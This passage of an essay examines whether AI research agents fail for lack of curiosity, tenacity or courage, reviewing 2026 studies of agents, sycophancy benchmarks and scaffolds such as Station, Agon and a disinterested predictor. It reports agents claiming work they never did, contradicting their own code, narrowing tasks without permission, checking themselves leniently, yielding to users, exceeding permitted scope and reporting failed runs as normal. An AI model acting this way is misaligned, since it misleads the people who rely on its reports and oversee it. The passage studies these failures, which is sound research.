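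Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, goes further in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. The document describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. Anthropic hopes that Claude will care about the truth, follow the evidence where it leads, and examine convenient conclusions at least as strictly as inconvenient ones. The constitution says this can take courage, for example to disagree with experts or tell people what they would rather not hear.

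This is closer to responsibilism, because it includes a motive as well as behaviour. The motive is much harder to verify. Training rewards what a model produces, and a model that cared about the truth might produce the same words as one that had only learned to write as if it cared.

Courage is even harder to attribute to a machine. Claude may displease a user by telling him that his business plan will fail, but Baehr's definition of courage requires an apparent threat to the speaker's own well-being. Anthropic treats it as an open question whether Claude has interests that anyone could harm. If it has none, Claude can be candid but not courageous, though candour would be enough for a user about to invest his savings.

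Anthropic acknowledges that its training may not produce the character its constitution describes, so the constitution can't be evidence that the training succeeded. To test candour, somebody could show the model Victor's maps of phone masts and dying trees in several conversations, with the user proud of the maps in some and hoping to see them discredited in others. A candid model would find the same faults each time. If its verdict changed with the user's hopes, the training would have failed in that respect, even if the model wrote well about courage.

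## Do AI research systems fail for want of curiosity, tenacity or courage?

AI research agents often stop too early, accept weak checks of their own work and agree with people who are wrong. A human researcher who behaved like this might lack tenacity or courage, or might not care about the answer. She might also lack skill, have lost her notes, or have no good way to tell that her work was bad. Several studies published in 2026 give some evidence about which of these explanations applies to AI agents.

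A research agent usually consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program that calls the model repeatedly, stores its results and determines the model's next step. A failure can therefore come from the model, the scaffold, or the way people set the task.

### Fifteen open problems

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave agents research tasks that nobody had yet done. Ten scientists, most of them from United States national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers. In one, the agent had to find out how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method could tolerate. About half of the tasks were exploratory like this one, so the agent had to decide what experiment would answer the question.

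Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and a full statement of the conditions its own paper had to meet. It had internet access, ample computing power and no time limit. Because agents in early trials had often ended their sessions with the work unfinished, the researchers relaunched each agent up to five times, until it judged its submission complete.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra graded every submission four times against checklists of the scientists' conditions. A valid submission had to be honest, complete and good enough for the scientist who had proposed the problem. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 was valid, and only one was both honest and complete. The integrity check failed 114 of them. In 90 submissions the paper did not match its own code, in 85 it reported numbers that the records contradicted, and in 68 it reported work the agent had never done.

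| Model | Papers that passed every integrity item (of 15) | Share of the scientists' conditions met | Papers that claimed work not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 84% | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 75% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 80% | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 71% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 67% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 60% | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 53% | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 52% | 9 |
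| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 44% | 11 |

The total failure is partly due to strict marking, because a paper failed if it missed a single item. If a checklist had 20 items and an agent had an independent 84 per cent chance of meeting each, it would meet all of them only about 3 per cent of the time. But when Lee and colleagues accepted any paper that met 90 per cent of the scientist's conditions for success, the best agent still succeeded on only 4 of 15 problems.

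GPT-6 Astra also graded its own papers, and it ranked first. To check the grading, Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to read some of the papers without knowing which agent had written them. All 41 of the scientists' judgements about whether a paper had met its goal agreed with the automatic ones. But those papers came from three other models, so Astra could still have graded its own papers leniently.

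Lee and colleagues then read the records of 64 runs to find out what had gone wrong. In 58 of them, the agent checked its own work too leniently. In 34, it noticed that it was missing a requirement but carried on without fixing the problem. In 21, it narrowed the task without permission, for example by running fewer experiments or making an easier comparison.

The paper describes these 64 runs as a sample from 105 submissions, although there were 135, and does not explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that the figure comes from an earlier draft with seven agents, since seven times 15 is 105. The description of the set-up also names only seven models, omitting GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and one passage calls GPT-5.6 Sol the only agent to pass the integrity check, which the final results contradict. According to the paper, the sample includes all nine agents, but it is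 unclear how well it represents the two that did best on the scientists' conditions.

One of the lenient checks looks like a plain mistake. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included them at only one. It then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished. This program took its list of experiments from the first, so it reported 41 runs out of 41, although four planned runs had never started. A conscientious person could make the same mistake. If Marta copied her list of traps from her map of where she had hung them, she wouldn't notice a valley she had forgotten.

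Better checking would not have helped in another case, because the system had identified what the scientist wanted and recorded that it had not achieved it. GPT-5.6 Sol was working on a new way to calculate the forces between atoms in metals. After substantial attempts to improve its method, it recorded that the method missed one of the main targets and did worse than the old one on all three additional metals. It then wrote the paper, confirmed that its records were complete, and finished.

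This looks more like a failure of tenacity, but honestly reporting a failure can be the right choice. Whether the agent gave up too early depends on how likely another attempt was to succeed, and nobody estimated that. The agent had no time limit and plenty of computing power, so it had less reason to stop than Marta does at the end of a summer.

### Tenacity

The clearest evidence about tenacity comes from an experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Agents were given the central questions of two unpublished AI research papers, but not the papers' answers. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt and how far people can control those personalities. The other was how to detect when a model for analysing tables receives data unlike the data it was built for.

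Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the resulting papers as they would conference submissions. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the paper on personalities a 2 and the paper on detection a 1, both clear rejections.

In trial runs, agents had settled on an approach too quickly, so the researchers told them to explore for 48 hours before writing anything. A second AI reviewer could lift this restriction if it thought the agent had explored enough. The agent working on personalities planned to compare three methods over about two days. It tried the first, saw some encouraging results, and ended its exploration after five hours without testing the other two.

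The agent working on detection considered six approaches and dropped all of them within 14 hours, based on small experiments with artificial data. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of trying a seventh approach, it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original study, called this "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful tests.

Dropping a hypothesis after a weak test is an error of reasoning as well as a lack of perseverance. If Marta's traps are poor, catching nothing all summer only slightly lowers the chance that her insect exists. Similarly, finding no effect in a small experiment is weak evidence against the effect if the experiment would probably have missed it anyway. An agent that understood this would have run a bigger experiment, whether or not it wanted to know the answer.

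The agents wavered over their approaches but were stubborn about their papers. They sent drafts to AI reviewers throughout the project, and none of the fifteen rounds of self-review ended in acceptance. Both agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again with a new approach. The detection paper went through ten rounds of this review and revision. One agent declared its work complete seven hours before a deadline, shortly after another rejection.

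This is close to the pattern in Yin and colleagues' study of failed grant applications, where people who kept trying without improving eventually gave up. It also shows that the lack of a good check can't be the whole explanation, because the agents had AI reviews that repeatedly rated the paper as bad. Those reviews were an imperfect check, though, because they mixed the fatal flaws with many trivial ones and usually gave a "weak reject" where the human experts saw no hope. A young researcher with only those reviews might also have concluded that one more revision would be enough.

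Elsewhere in the project, the same agents were extremely persistent. They ran hundreds of experiments and got past every technical obstacle except one fault in the scaffold. When four rented computers kept crashing, an agent traced the crashes to a missing folder and fixed the problem. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors they could not resolve.

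These agents persisted when a computer gave them clear feedback on whether something was broken or fixed, but they did badly when they had to judge for themselves whether an idea deserved more work. This difference supports the explanation that they lacked a clear signal or the skill to work without one. Wanting to find the truth would have given them a reason to seek a better signal, but would not have provided it.

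Poor planning explains some of the early stopping too. Both agents spent less than half the money available for the model. When the researchers repeated the detection problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, that agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out ideas and had too little left to test the best one properly or write it up. It is hard to attribute both stopping with money left and running out of money to a shared lack of determination. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents trained on human writing misjudge how much they can do in an hour, since they can revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon.

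Lost context probably mattered less. A fault in the scaffold forced one agent to restart its session 14 times and the other five times, losing some context each time, yet their papers were about equally bad. But both agents also forgot instructions they had acknowledged earlier, including the page limit, so they had trouble keeping track of a long project even without the fault.

Two problems are too few to support a general conclusion, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some leading members of the team were already known to doubt that AI systems will soon improve themselves without human help. The co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgement, or had become locked into their early beliefs. The instructions required the agents to write a paper, with no option to report that they had nothing worth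 publishing, which may have contributed to the negative result.

That requirement suggests another way to describe the failures. Paul seemed to be pursuing the answer, but he was persistent in pursuing his bonus. Similarly, an agent that keeps revising a paper after abandoning the question is behaving as if its goal were a finished paper. To test this, a researcher could let some agents submit a good plan for the next experiment instead. If they worked on the question for longer than agents that had to submit a paper, the others probably stopped because they had been asked for a paper.

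A third study, *SciExplore* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), tested how well AI systems search for information. Its 103 tasks included identifying a paper from a vague description of its method and finding the references missing from a paragraph. The study kept only questions that people couldn't answer with a search engine in ten minutes. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and the best system, OpenAI Deep Research, scored 49 per cent overall.

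Tang and colleagues list "premature abandonment" among the causes of failure. Agents often declared a task unsolvable after a few unsuccessful searches, treating the lack of an immediate match as proof that what they were looking for did not exist. Other agents searched for a long time without success and then invented details to make a near match fit the question. Tang and colleagues give examples of both faults but do not report how often each occurred.

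They also found that systems that searched more tended to do better. GPT-5.1 made fewer than two searches per question on average and had a low success rate. But this doesn't show that extra searching caused the success. Gemini 3 Pro with an ordinary search tool scored 46 per cent, better than two of the three agents designed for long searches. Giving GPT-5.1 a search tool lowered its score on questions about scientific databases from 18 to 15 per cent.

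The way the agents searched may explain why they gave up. A human expert looking for a chemical in a database narrows the candidates with one filter after another. The agents tended to guess the answer from memory and use the search tool to confirm it. Someone who searches like that has little left to do when her guesses run out, however much she wants the answer. She needs a better method, because telling her to persevere would only produce more guesses.

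Working for longer is also a poor sign of tenacity. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro typically worked on a problem for 19.5 hours and GPT-5.6 Sol for 2.9, but GPT-5.6 Sol's papers were much better. Across the runs of any one agent, they found no link between time spent on a problem and the quality of the paper. This second comparison is limited evidence because the problems differed. A hard problem may take longer and still produce a worse paper, which would hide any benefit from the additional work.

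More persistence would not always have been an improvement either. In 2026, highly persistent agents also pursued their assigned goals beyond the scope they had permission to work in, so tenacity without judgement is not a virtue. Marta should treat a storm as an obstacle to overcome, but not a grower's refusal to let her into his orchard. If she climbed his fence at night to hang her traps, she would still meet the behavioural definition of persistence, because she would be returning to her course after a disturbance. Training that rewards an agent for getting past whatever stops it could make it better at overcoming practical obstacles, but also at getting around restrictions it should respect.

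### Curiosity

An agent given a question and a deadline has little occasion to show curiosity. Still, the evidence from Kirgis and colleagues is partly encouraging, because both experts found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable, interesting and close to their own first ideas. But one of the experts, David Africa, saw the hypotheses grow "narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one. So the agents could think of good questions at the start of a project but were bad at finding new ones after discarding their first ideas.

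One of the scientists who worked with Lee and colleagues noticed that an agent's paper summarised previous studies correctly but did not explain how they had motivated its own study. The paper had met the automatic grader's criteria because it included all the comparisons. A curious researcher would have found something in those earlier studies that needed explaining and started her own experiment from there. But perhaps the agent could have explained its choices and just wrote a bad introduction.

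In *CURIOUSTOGETHER*, Borah, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of asking questions. They had copies of small open models work in groups on eight kinds of task, and told all, one or none of the copies in a group to be curious and ask the others questions. For example, when a group had to decide whether a Boeing 737 could fly nonstop from New York to Tokyo, a curious member might ask the others how far the aircraft can fly.

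Groups with curious members did better on seven of the eight tasks. The ideas in their stories were up to 20.6 per cent more varied, and their rate of stereotyped answers about men's and women's roles was 14.9 percentage points lower. They did only slightly better on reasoning tasks, where a question is most likely to uncover a missing fact.

Borah and colleagues say that by curiosity they mean a kind of instruction, not a human-like trait. Their experiment shows that even small models can ask useful questions when told to, but not whether they would have asked without the instruction, which is what the trait of curiosity would add.

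Researchers could test this by leaving an essential fact out of a task without telling the agent it may ask. Suppose Marta gives an agent her photographs and asks what share of the trees are infected, but forgets to say that she took half of them before the pruning crew removed the diseased branches. A good inquirer would notice that the two halves look different and ask why. The test would also need tasks with nothing missing, because otherwise an agent could get full marks by always asking for more information.

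*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a user who asked a model for code that relied on "the hypothetical library 'FastJSON'". The model wrote the code and added that the library was significantly faster than the standard one, although according to DeVilling no such library exists. The model should have asked where the user had heard of the library, or said that it had no information about it.

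This could have happened even if the model was not indifferent to whether the library existed. It may have had no way to look the library up, or may have taken "hypothetical" to mean that it should answer as if the library were real. People who train models on single exchanges also reward the immediate reply, and a question delays the answer. A model trained this way has had little chance to learn that asking first can produce a better result. That would be a gap in its experience, which developers could fill by including conversations in which a question improves the result.

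### Courage

The closest thing to cowardice in language models is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Researchers often measure it by objecting to a model's answer and seeing whether the model changes it. The change can be an improvement, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* uses the term progressive sycophancy for cases where the user's objection leads the model to correct a wrong answer. Only what the paper calls regressive sycophancy, in which the model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one, resembles a failure of courage.

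Measured rates of models changing their answers when challenged vary widely. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers in 4 to 11 per cent of cases. When the user asserted something false, they changed 15 to 34 per cent of their answers, and 13 to 27.5 per cent of cases were changes from a correct answer to a wrong one. Earlier work cited in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that the same question reversed 46 per cent of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. The models and tasks differed, so the lower figure doesn't prove that models have become firmer. The rates also depend on small changes in method, such as whether the user phrases the false claim as a statement or a question.

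*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports that heavier pressure from the user was generally less effective on models that answer questions about pictures. When the user put pressure on them once, a plain statement of the wrong answer succeeded 58 per cent of the time on average, compared with 45 per cent for an appeal to authority and 40 per cent for social pressure. One would expect the reverse if the models gave way out of something like fear. The result suggests that they treated the user's statement as information about the picture, which in a person would be credulity rather than cowardice.

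The lack of a good check explains another part of the pattern. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), eight models almost always held on to well-known facts, whatever pressure the user applied. On puzzles, they accepted the user's wrong answer more often when refuting it took more clues. Giving way in such cases can be reasonable. If a colleague told Marta she had misidentified a rare leafhopper, and she couldn't easily check, she should become less sure.

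But training on human approval would produce much the same pattern. It usually has three steps, which DeVilling describes:

1. Developers train a model to imitate good answers.
2. People compare pairs of the model's answers and choose the better one, and the developers train a second model to predict their choices.
3. The developers adjust the first model so that its answers score highly with the second.

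DeVilling argues that people tend to prefer confident, complete and agreeable answers, so the model learns to give pleasing answers whether or not they are well grounded. He compares the result to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech produced without regard for its truth. His paper is a philosophical argument, with no new measurements of how training changes a model.

Suppose the people comparing answers always choose the correct one when they can check it, and choose the one that agrees with the user seven times out of ten when they can't. Training then rewards a model for standing firm on familiar facts and for giving way on obscure ones. DeVilling goes too far when he says that truth has no influence on the reward, because in this example truth decides every case that people can check. But the model doesn't learn to be equally firm when nobody can check.

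To distinguish this explanation from a lack of knowledge, researchers need to know whether the model had the right answer when it gave way. Asch did this with people by letting them write their answers privately. Researchers can do something similar with a model by altering its internal activity and seeing what changes. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites a study that did so and traced the behaviour to a late stage of processing, which overrode a correct answer the model had already represented. If that result holds widely, some models give way on questions they could have answered, and lack of skill can't explain those cases.

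Even then, approval training may not be the cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which tests models at different stages of training, rejects the usual explanation in its title. A model might also learn to agree from the human writing it first imitates, in which people often defer to whoever they are talking to.

Whatever the cause, giving way to a user can do more damage in research than in conversation. An agent that accepts a false claim at the start of a project may build a week of experiments on it. If Victor told such an agent that the masts went up just before the trees began to die, it might never look up the dates. The scaffold could make the agent check every factual claim a user makes, or have a second model assess the evidence without seeing what the user thinks. Neither remedy involves courage, which requires something to lose.

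An agent can also be too firm. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested whether agents follow the data they are given. They took 18 questions about measurements of gene activity in single cells and made versions of the data files with the evidence for the correct answer removed or reversed. Agents using Claude models answered 95 per cent of the questions correctly with the original data and 83 per cent with no data, so they already knew most of the answers.

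Zhang and Li then counted a correct answer only if the agent also changed or qualified it when the evidence was missing, and switched to the other answer when the evidence supported it. By that measure, the agents succeeded only 41 per cent of the time. In one run, the researchers had deleted the gene that identifies a certain type of cell. The agent noticed that the gene was missing but still gave it as the answer, because it was "the only option left".

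The agent had some reason to keep its answer, because the gene really does identify those cells, and a biologist whose file contradicted the textbooks might suspect the file. But she would say so, and if asked what this file showed, she would not report what she remembered from her training. Agents face the same two demands as the historian, who ought to keep her belief when threatened and give it up in response to a document. Agents in these studies sometimes failed to meet each demand, but the studies used different models and tasks, so they do not show that any one agent fails both.

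When Zhang and Li hid the names of the genes in ten of the tasks, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58 to 93 per cent. The agents could evidently read the data, and did so more often when they could no longer rely on memory. Hiding the names was enough to change what the agents did, whereas a person with the same habit might need to become more open-minded.

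## Can the benefits be had without an agent that wants to find out?

Whether a machine needs the intellectual virtues depends partly on why people need them. The philosopher Philippa Foot argued in *Virtues and Vices* (1978) that virtues are corrective. Each one helps people resist a temptation or makes up for a motive that is usually too weak. Industriousness is a virtue only because idleness tempts people, and courage is a virtue because fear often keeps people from doing what they should. Charity makes up for people's tendency to care less about others' good than about their own.

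Foot was writing about moral virtues, but her idea also applies well to tenacity and intellectual courage. Marta needs tenacity because she gets tired and discouraged, and courage because she is afraid of losing her post. A program that watches her traps through cameras all night doesn't need either trait, because it doesn't get tired or discouraged and has no post to lose.

Other parts of good inquiry do not correct a weakness, such as choosing a problem worth solving and working out what to change when an approach fails. Someone who never felt tired or afraid would still have to do both. Polanyi thought that an inquiry without passion would get lost in trivialities. Tirelessness does not prevent this, since a program that never gets bored could weigh every pebble on Marta's coast.

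AI systems also have weaknesses of their own, such as a tendency to agree with the user or to declare a paper finished too soon. On Foot's view, they would need correctives that people don't. But a developer can build a corrective into the scaffold instead of the system's character.

### Buying persistence

The simplest substitute for tenacity is to have a system make a set number of attempts, which does not require it to want the answer. Suppose an AI system has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem each time it tries, and the tries are independent. The chance that 300 tries all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so the system will succeed about 95 per cent of the time.

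Now suppose that the system's method cannot solve half of all problems, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. The chance of success after 300 tries falls to about 48 per cent, and more tries would hardly raise it.

| Tries | Chance of success if the method can solve the problem | Chance of success if half of all problems are impossible | Chance that the problem is solvable, if every try has failed |
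|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 32% | 27% |
| 300 | 95% | 48% | 5% |
| 900 | 99.99% | 50% | 0.01% |

After 300 failures, the system's owner should usually spend the remaining money on a different method. The same reasoning applies to Marta's traps, where each summer without a catch lowered the chance that there was an insect to catch.

Repetition is much more useful when each try draws on the results of earlier ones. Suppose a man is trying to open a lock with 100 settings. If he picks a setting at random each time and forgets what he has tried, he will need 100 tries on average. If he crosses off the settings that fail, he will need about 50. If the lock also shows whether the right number is higher or lower, he will never need more than seven. Most failed experiments provide less information than that lock does, but they provide some, and a scaffold can store it for later tries.

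Repetition also requires a reliable way to recognise success. Suppose the problem is impossible, and the checker wrongly passes one bad answer in 100. Over 300 tries, the chance that it passes at least one bad answer is again about 95 per cent. So an agent that makes many tries with a weak checker will almost always appear to succeed, even when the problem has no solution. This matters in practice because most of the agents whose records Lee and colleagues read had checked their own work too leniently.

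AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, shows what repeated trial and error can achieve with a good checker. A person supplies a working program and a second program that scores any version of the first. Language models propose changes, the scorer tests each new version, and the surrounding software keeps the best ones to change further. The system found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, a result anyone can confirm by algebra. The comparable method, based on a technique Volker Strassen published in 1969, needs 49.

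Nothing in that loop has to care about multiplication. But people chose the problem and wrote the scorer, and few questions allow one. Marta, for example, has no program that can score a hunch about dying trees. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, observe that recent successes have mostly come in fields with clear measures of progress or tightly prescribed procedures. Kitcher's model of prize-seeking chemists relied on a similar advantage, since everyone in it could recognise the right structure.

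### Correctives in the scaffold

*AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that works without a fixed scorer. A user describes a topic in one to three paragraphs, and groups of language-model agents develop ideas, run experiments and write papers. Each group repeats a loop in which one agent produces something and another tries to find fault with it. During the experiments, for example, one agent plans, a second carries out the plan, and a third checks whether the reported results are real. A separate reviewer then decides whether the work is ready to write up. If it isn't, the system reads more of the literature and goes back to the experiments.

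One of Agon's rules imitates tenacity quite closely. A reviewing agent scores each idea from 1 to 9, and the system keeps revising the idea until the number of versions is at least the score minus two. An idea that scores 9 goes through at least seven versions, and one that scores 4 goes through at least two. More promising ideas should get more work, and under this rule they do, provided the reviewer is good at judging which ideas are promising.

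Another rule partly replaces boldness. The developers found that reviewing agents preferred safe ideas, so they made the reviewer judge an idea's chance of success and its possible impact separately, then look up the score in a table. An unlikely idea with exceptional impact scores 6, the same as a likely idea with medium impact. An agent can follow the table without the boldness a young scientist might need to back the unlikely idea, because the agent has no career to risk.

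Sun and colleagues found many kinds of failure even so, and they attribute six to a lack of motivation.

| Failure | What the agents do | Repair that Sun and colleagues list |
|---|---|---|
| Premature abandonment | Drop an idea after one negative result | A loop |
| Premature convergence on writing | Start the paper with key experiments unfinished | A loop |
| Literature avoidance | Improvise instead of reading the manual | A loop and a person |
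| Learned helplessness | Wait for a human decision that nobody needs to make | A person, case by case |
| Exploration refusal | Keep refining the same mediocre method | A person who keeps watch |
| Absence of vision and taste | Complete the assigned task without asking what would be interesting | A person, case by case |

According to this list, loops alone repair two of the six. But elsewhere, Sun and colleagues place premature abandonment among the failures that the system can neither detect nor fix, and write that no architectural change alone can remove it. Perhaps they mean that a loop catches particular cases without removing the tendency, but they don't explain the difference.

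Their diagnosis that the agents lack motivation is also doubtful. They infer it from a comparison with a domestic cat, which they say will try to open a locked food container for twenty days in a row. But they also write that an agent gives up because it has no experience of how often first experiments fail. That is a lack of knowledge, and telling the agent the usual failure rate might help. The cat's persistence wouldn't be good inquiry either if it scratched at the same corner of the lid every day.

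The failure most relevant to Marta is failing to notice that something needs explaining, which is not on the motivational list. In a robotics project, a trained controller never touched its target object in 1,280 attempts, and the system reported every attempt as a normal completion. Marta's inquiry began when she saw that something about the trees needed explaining. If a system doesn't notice such things, no budget or loop will make up for it unless somebody has already told the system what to look out for.

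All of this comes from the developers' own account of their system, not a controlled experiment. It shows which fixes they thought they needed, but it is weak evidence of how well each one works.

### Agents that may not quit

Du and Chung came closer to an experiment. In their system, called Station, six agents choose their own lines of research, run experiments and publish papers for one another. Du and Chung worried that the agents would drift towards easy questions, so they added two mechanisms. A supervising agent makes the others commit to a line of research for a fixed number of rounds, and lets them change course only in exceptional cases. Every 50 rounds, each agent also has to stop and consider whether a human researcher would find its work worth continuing.

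To test Station, Du and Chung took the main questions from three recent papers on machine learning, hid the papers' findings and turned off internet access. One question was whether an AI trained on a box-pushing puzzle forms plans internally. They divided each paper's findings into about ten parts and counted how many the agents rediscovered.

Station recovered 62.7 per cent on average. Two other research systems, one of them run with three different models, recovered between 14 and 21 per cent given the same experiment time. But these systems differ from Station in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate what persistence contributed.

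In a further test on the box-pushing question, Station recovered 75.8 per cent of the findings with both mechanisms and 57.9 per cent without them. The best of the other systems recovered 19.2 per cent. The two mechanisms therefore account for less than a third of Station's lead on this question, and most of it must come from something else, such as having several different models pursue ideas they generate themselves.

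Projects lasted an average of 67 rounds with the mechanisms and 55.5 without them. The increase is unsurprising because the supervisor forbade the agents to quit, but how they used the time matters more. Agents without the mechanisms tended to keep measuring what the puzzle-playing AI represented, while agents with them more often went on to alter those representations and see whether its behaviour changed.

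This is fairly good evidence that enforced persistence can improve inquiry, although it comes from only three runs of each version on a single question. Du and Chung also removed both mechanisms together, so we can't tell which one helped. Chung co-wrote the paper the question came from, which may have made it easier to design a suitable test, though the agents never saw the paper's findings.

Station resembles the institute that has to remind Marta each April what she was trying to find out, in that the persistence comes from the arrangement and not from the agents. If the work still gets done, tenacity looks like a causal requirement that the arrangement can meet in place of the individual agent.

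The same arrangement helped much less with judgement. An author of the box-pushing paper rated 24 proposals in which the agents went beyond the paper's findings. Three-quarters scored only 1 or 2 out of 5, because they concentrated on details that would reveal little about the main question. Making an agent persist with such a proposal would only waste more time.

### Borrowed taste

If AI systems lack a sense of what is worth finding out, perhaps they can use a person's. In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a record, called kkanbu, of one researcher's views about which results matter and why. Their agents consulted it about what to read, what to test next, and what to follow up while looking for better ways to steer a simulated four-legged robot between obstacles.

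An earlier version of the system, without kkanbu, had drifted into small refinements of whichever method currently scored best. Zhang and colleagues therefore also required the agents to fill in a card before each experiment, with a prediction and the result that would refute it. The agents could not change either afterwards. The researchers then ran the system twice on eleven lines of research, once with kkanbu and once without, using the cards both times.

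Neither version drifted, and each recorded about three-quarters of its completed hypotheses as false. In one case without kkanbu, the robot's score rose by 2.6 points, but the system recorded the hypothesis as false because the card had required a rise of 3. A rule was enough to produce that verdict, though a scientist with a deadline might need some strength of character to record it.

The best newly trained controller also came from the version without kkanbu, after the agents revised a failed approach. Two attempts to make the robot better at avoiding obstacles had failed. When the agents analysed the failures, they found that the expert program the robot was learning from had never moved sideways in some 8.65 million recorded moments, so the robot had no example of a sidestep to copy. The agents taught the expert to brake and sidestep, recorded new examples, and trained the robot again.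 The agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues failed to make this kind of revision. This case suggests that a scaffold can encourage such revision by requiring an explanation for every failure, at least where a clear score shows whether the new approach is better.

kkanbu mostly influenced where the agents looked. With it, five experiments tried adjusting the robot's behaviour while it was running instead of training it differently. No experiment without it tried this. kkanbu also passed on lessons from one line of research to another, whereas without it seven lines separately worked out that the expert never moved sideways before one of them acted on the discovery. But kkanbu's hypotheses were no likelier to be right.

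Zhang and colleagues caution that a different researcher operated each version, so some of the differences may be due to the operators. They add that the rules both versions followed already contained much of the researcher's taste, for instance in how they scored the robots. The comparison therefore measures what having a record to consult adds to rules written by someone with taste, and it provides little evidence about a system that has neither the record nor such rules.

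Another weakness of a record of taste is that it can go out of date. A record of a leading chemist's taste in 1914 would still have listed more exact atomic weights as a worthwhile goal after they had stopped being interesting, until somebody noticed and updated it.

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, also emphasise how much people contribute. They distinguish creativity in a product from creativity in the process and the person behind it, and allow that agents already produce things that are new, surprising and valuable. But they note that the most original results so far have depended on careful prompts. They doubt that agents can transform a field's basic assumptions, partly because language models learn from existing human writing, though they admit that nobody knows how to test for this ability systematically. Their reason is not decisive, since human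 scientists also learn from existing writing.

### A predictor with no stake

Agon, Station and the robot system all use agents and try to correct them. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who founded the research organisation LawZero, wants a system whose central part is not an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. They argued that a system doesn't need human-like agency to produce hypotheses or design good experiments. Their main concern was safety, but their proposal is also the clearest attempt to carry out inquiry without an agent that wants to find out.

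Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a more detailed version. It has four parts:

1. A sorting process separates facts from claims. If Victor writes that phone masts are killing the olive trees, the data record only that Victor wrote it. Whether the masts are killing the trees becomes a separate statement with an unknown truth value.
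2. A predictor gives the probability that a statement is true, given other statements. Training pushes it towards the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from the same data.
3. An explainer proposes further statements that might help to answer a question, and the predictor estimates how likely each of them is.
4. A scaffold puts questions to the predictor and decides whether to release the answers. If the system needs to take any action, the scaffold has to arrange it in code that people can inspect.

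Suppose Marta asks how likely her new traps are to catch the carrier this summer. The explainer might propose that the carrier flies at night, and the predictor might give that a 60 per cent chance. If the predictor also estimates that the traps have a 50 per cent chance of success if the carrier flies at night and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't, the answer is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 34 per cent. Marta can see which assumption the figure depends on, and disagree with it.

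The most unusual feature is that training must ignore the consequences of the predictions. Suppose a predictor forecasts a fall in olive prices, so growers rush to sell and prices fall. If the developers rewarded it for being right, training could favour self-fulfilling predictions. Bengio and colleagues therefore train the predictor only on a fixed collection of data. Developers may add later events to a future collection as ordinary evidence, but nobody may select a predictor for what its predictions brought about.

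Bengio and colleagues illustrate neutrality about consequences with a number that starts at zero and moves up or down one step at a time. The published prediction affects which way it moves. A predictor could steer the number towards a goal of 5 by publishing whatever pushed it up when it was below 5 and down when it was above. A predictor that is neutral about consequences can't do this, because it would have to pull equally towards minus 5. Bengio and colleagues point out that this protection is incomplete, because this kind of neutrality still allows a pull towards zero, which treats positive and negative numbers alike.

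They also offer a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of accuracy before training begins, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If one predictor in a million were dangerous and training could multiply this by at most 1,000, the chance would be no more than one in 1,000. The inequality is reassuring only if *C* × *R* is small, which Bengio and colleagues support with arguments rather than measurements.

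A predictor of this sort could help to choose an experiment without wanting to know anything. Suppose it gives a 40 per cent chance that an insect carries the wilt. If Marta had to answer now, she should say that no insect does, and she would have a 60 per cent chance of being right. Suppose she could first enclose some trees in fine netting, and that they would stay healthy 90 per cent of the time if an insect is responsible and 20 per cent if it isn't. If she went by the result, her chance of being right would be 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8, or 84 per cent. A soil test that came out positive 60 per cent of the time if an insect is responsible and 50 per cent otherwise would leave that chance at 60 per cent. A short program could make this comparison for thousands of possible tests and recommend the netting.

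This replaces part of what curiosity does, because it finds the test that would reveal the most about a given question. Somebody still has to supply the question, and something has to generate netting as a candidate test. The explainer might generate such tests, since a possible test is just another statement to propose.

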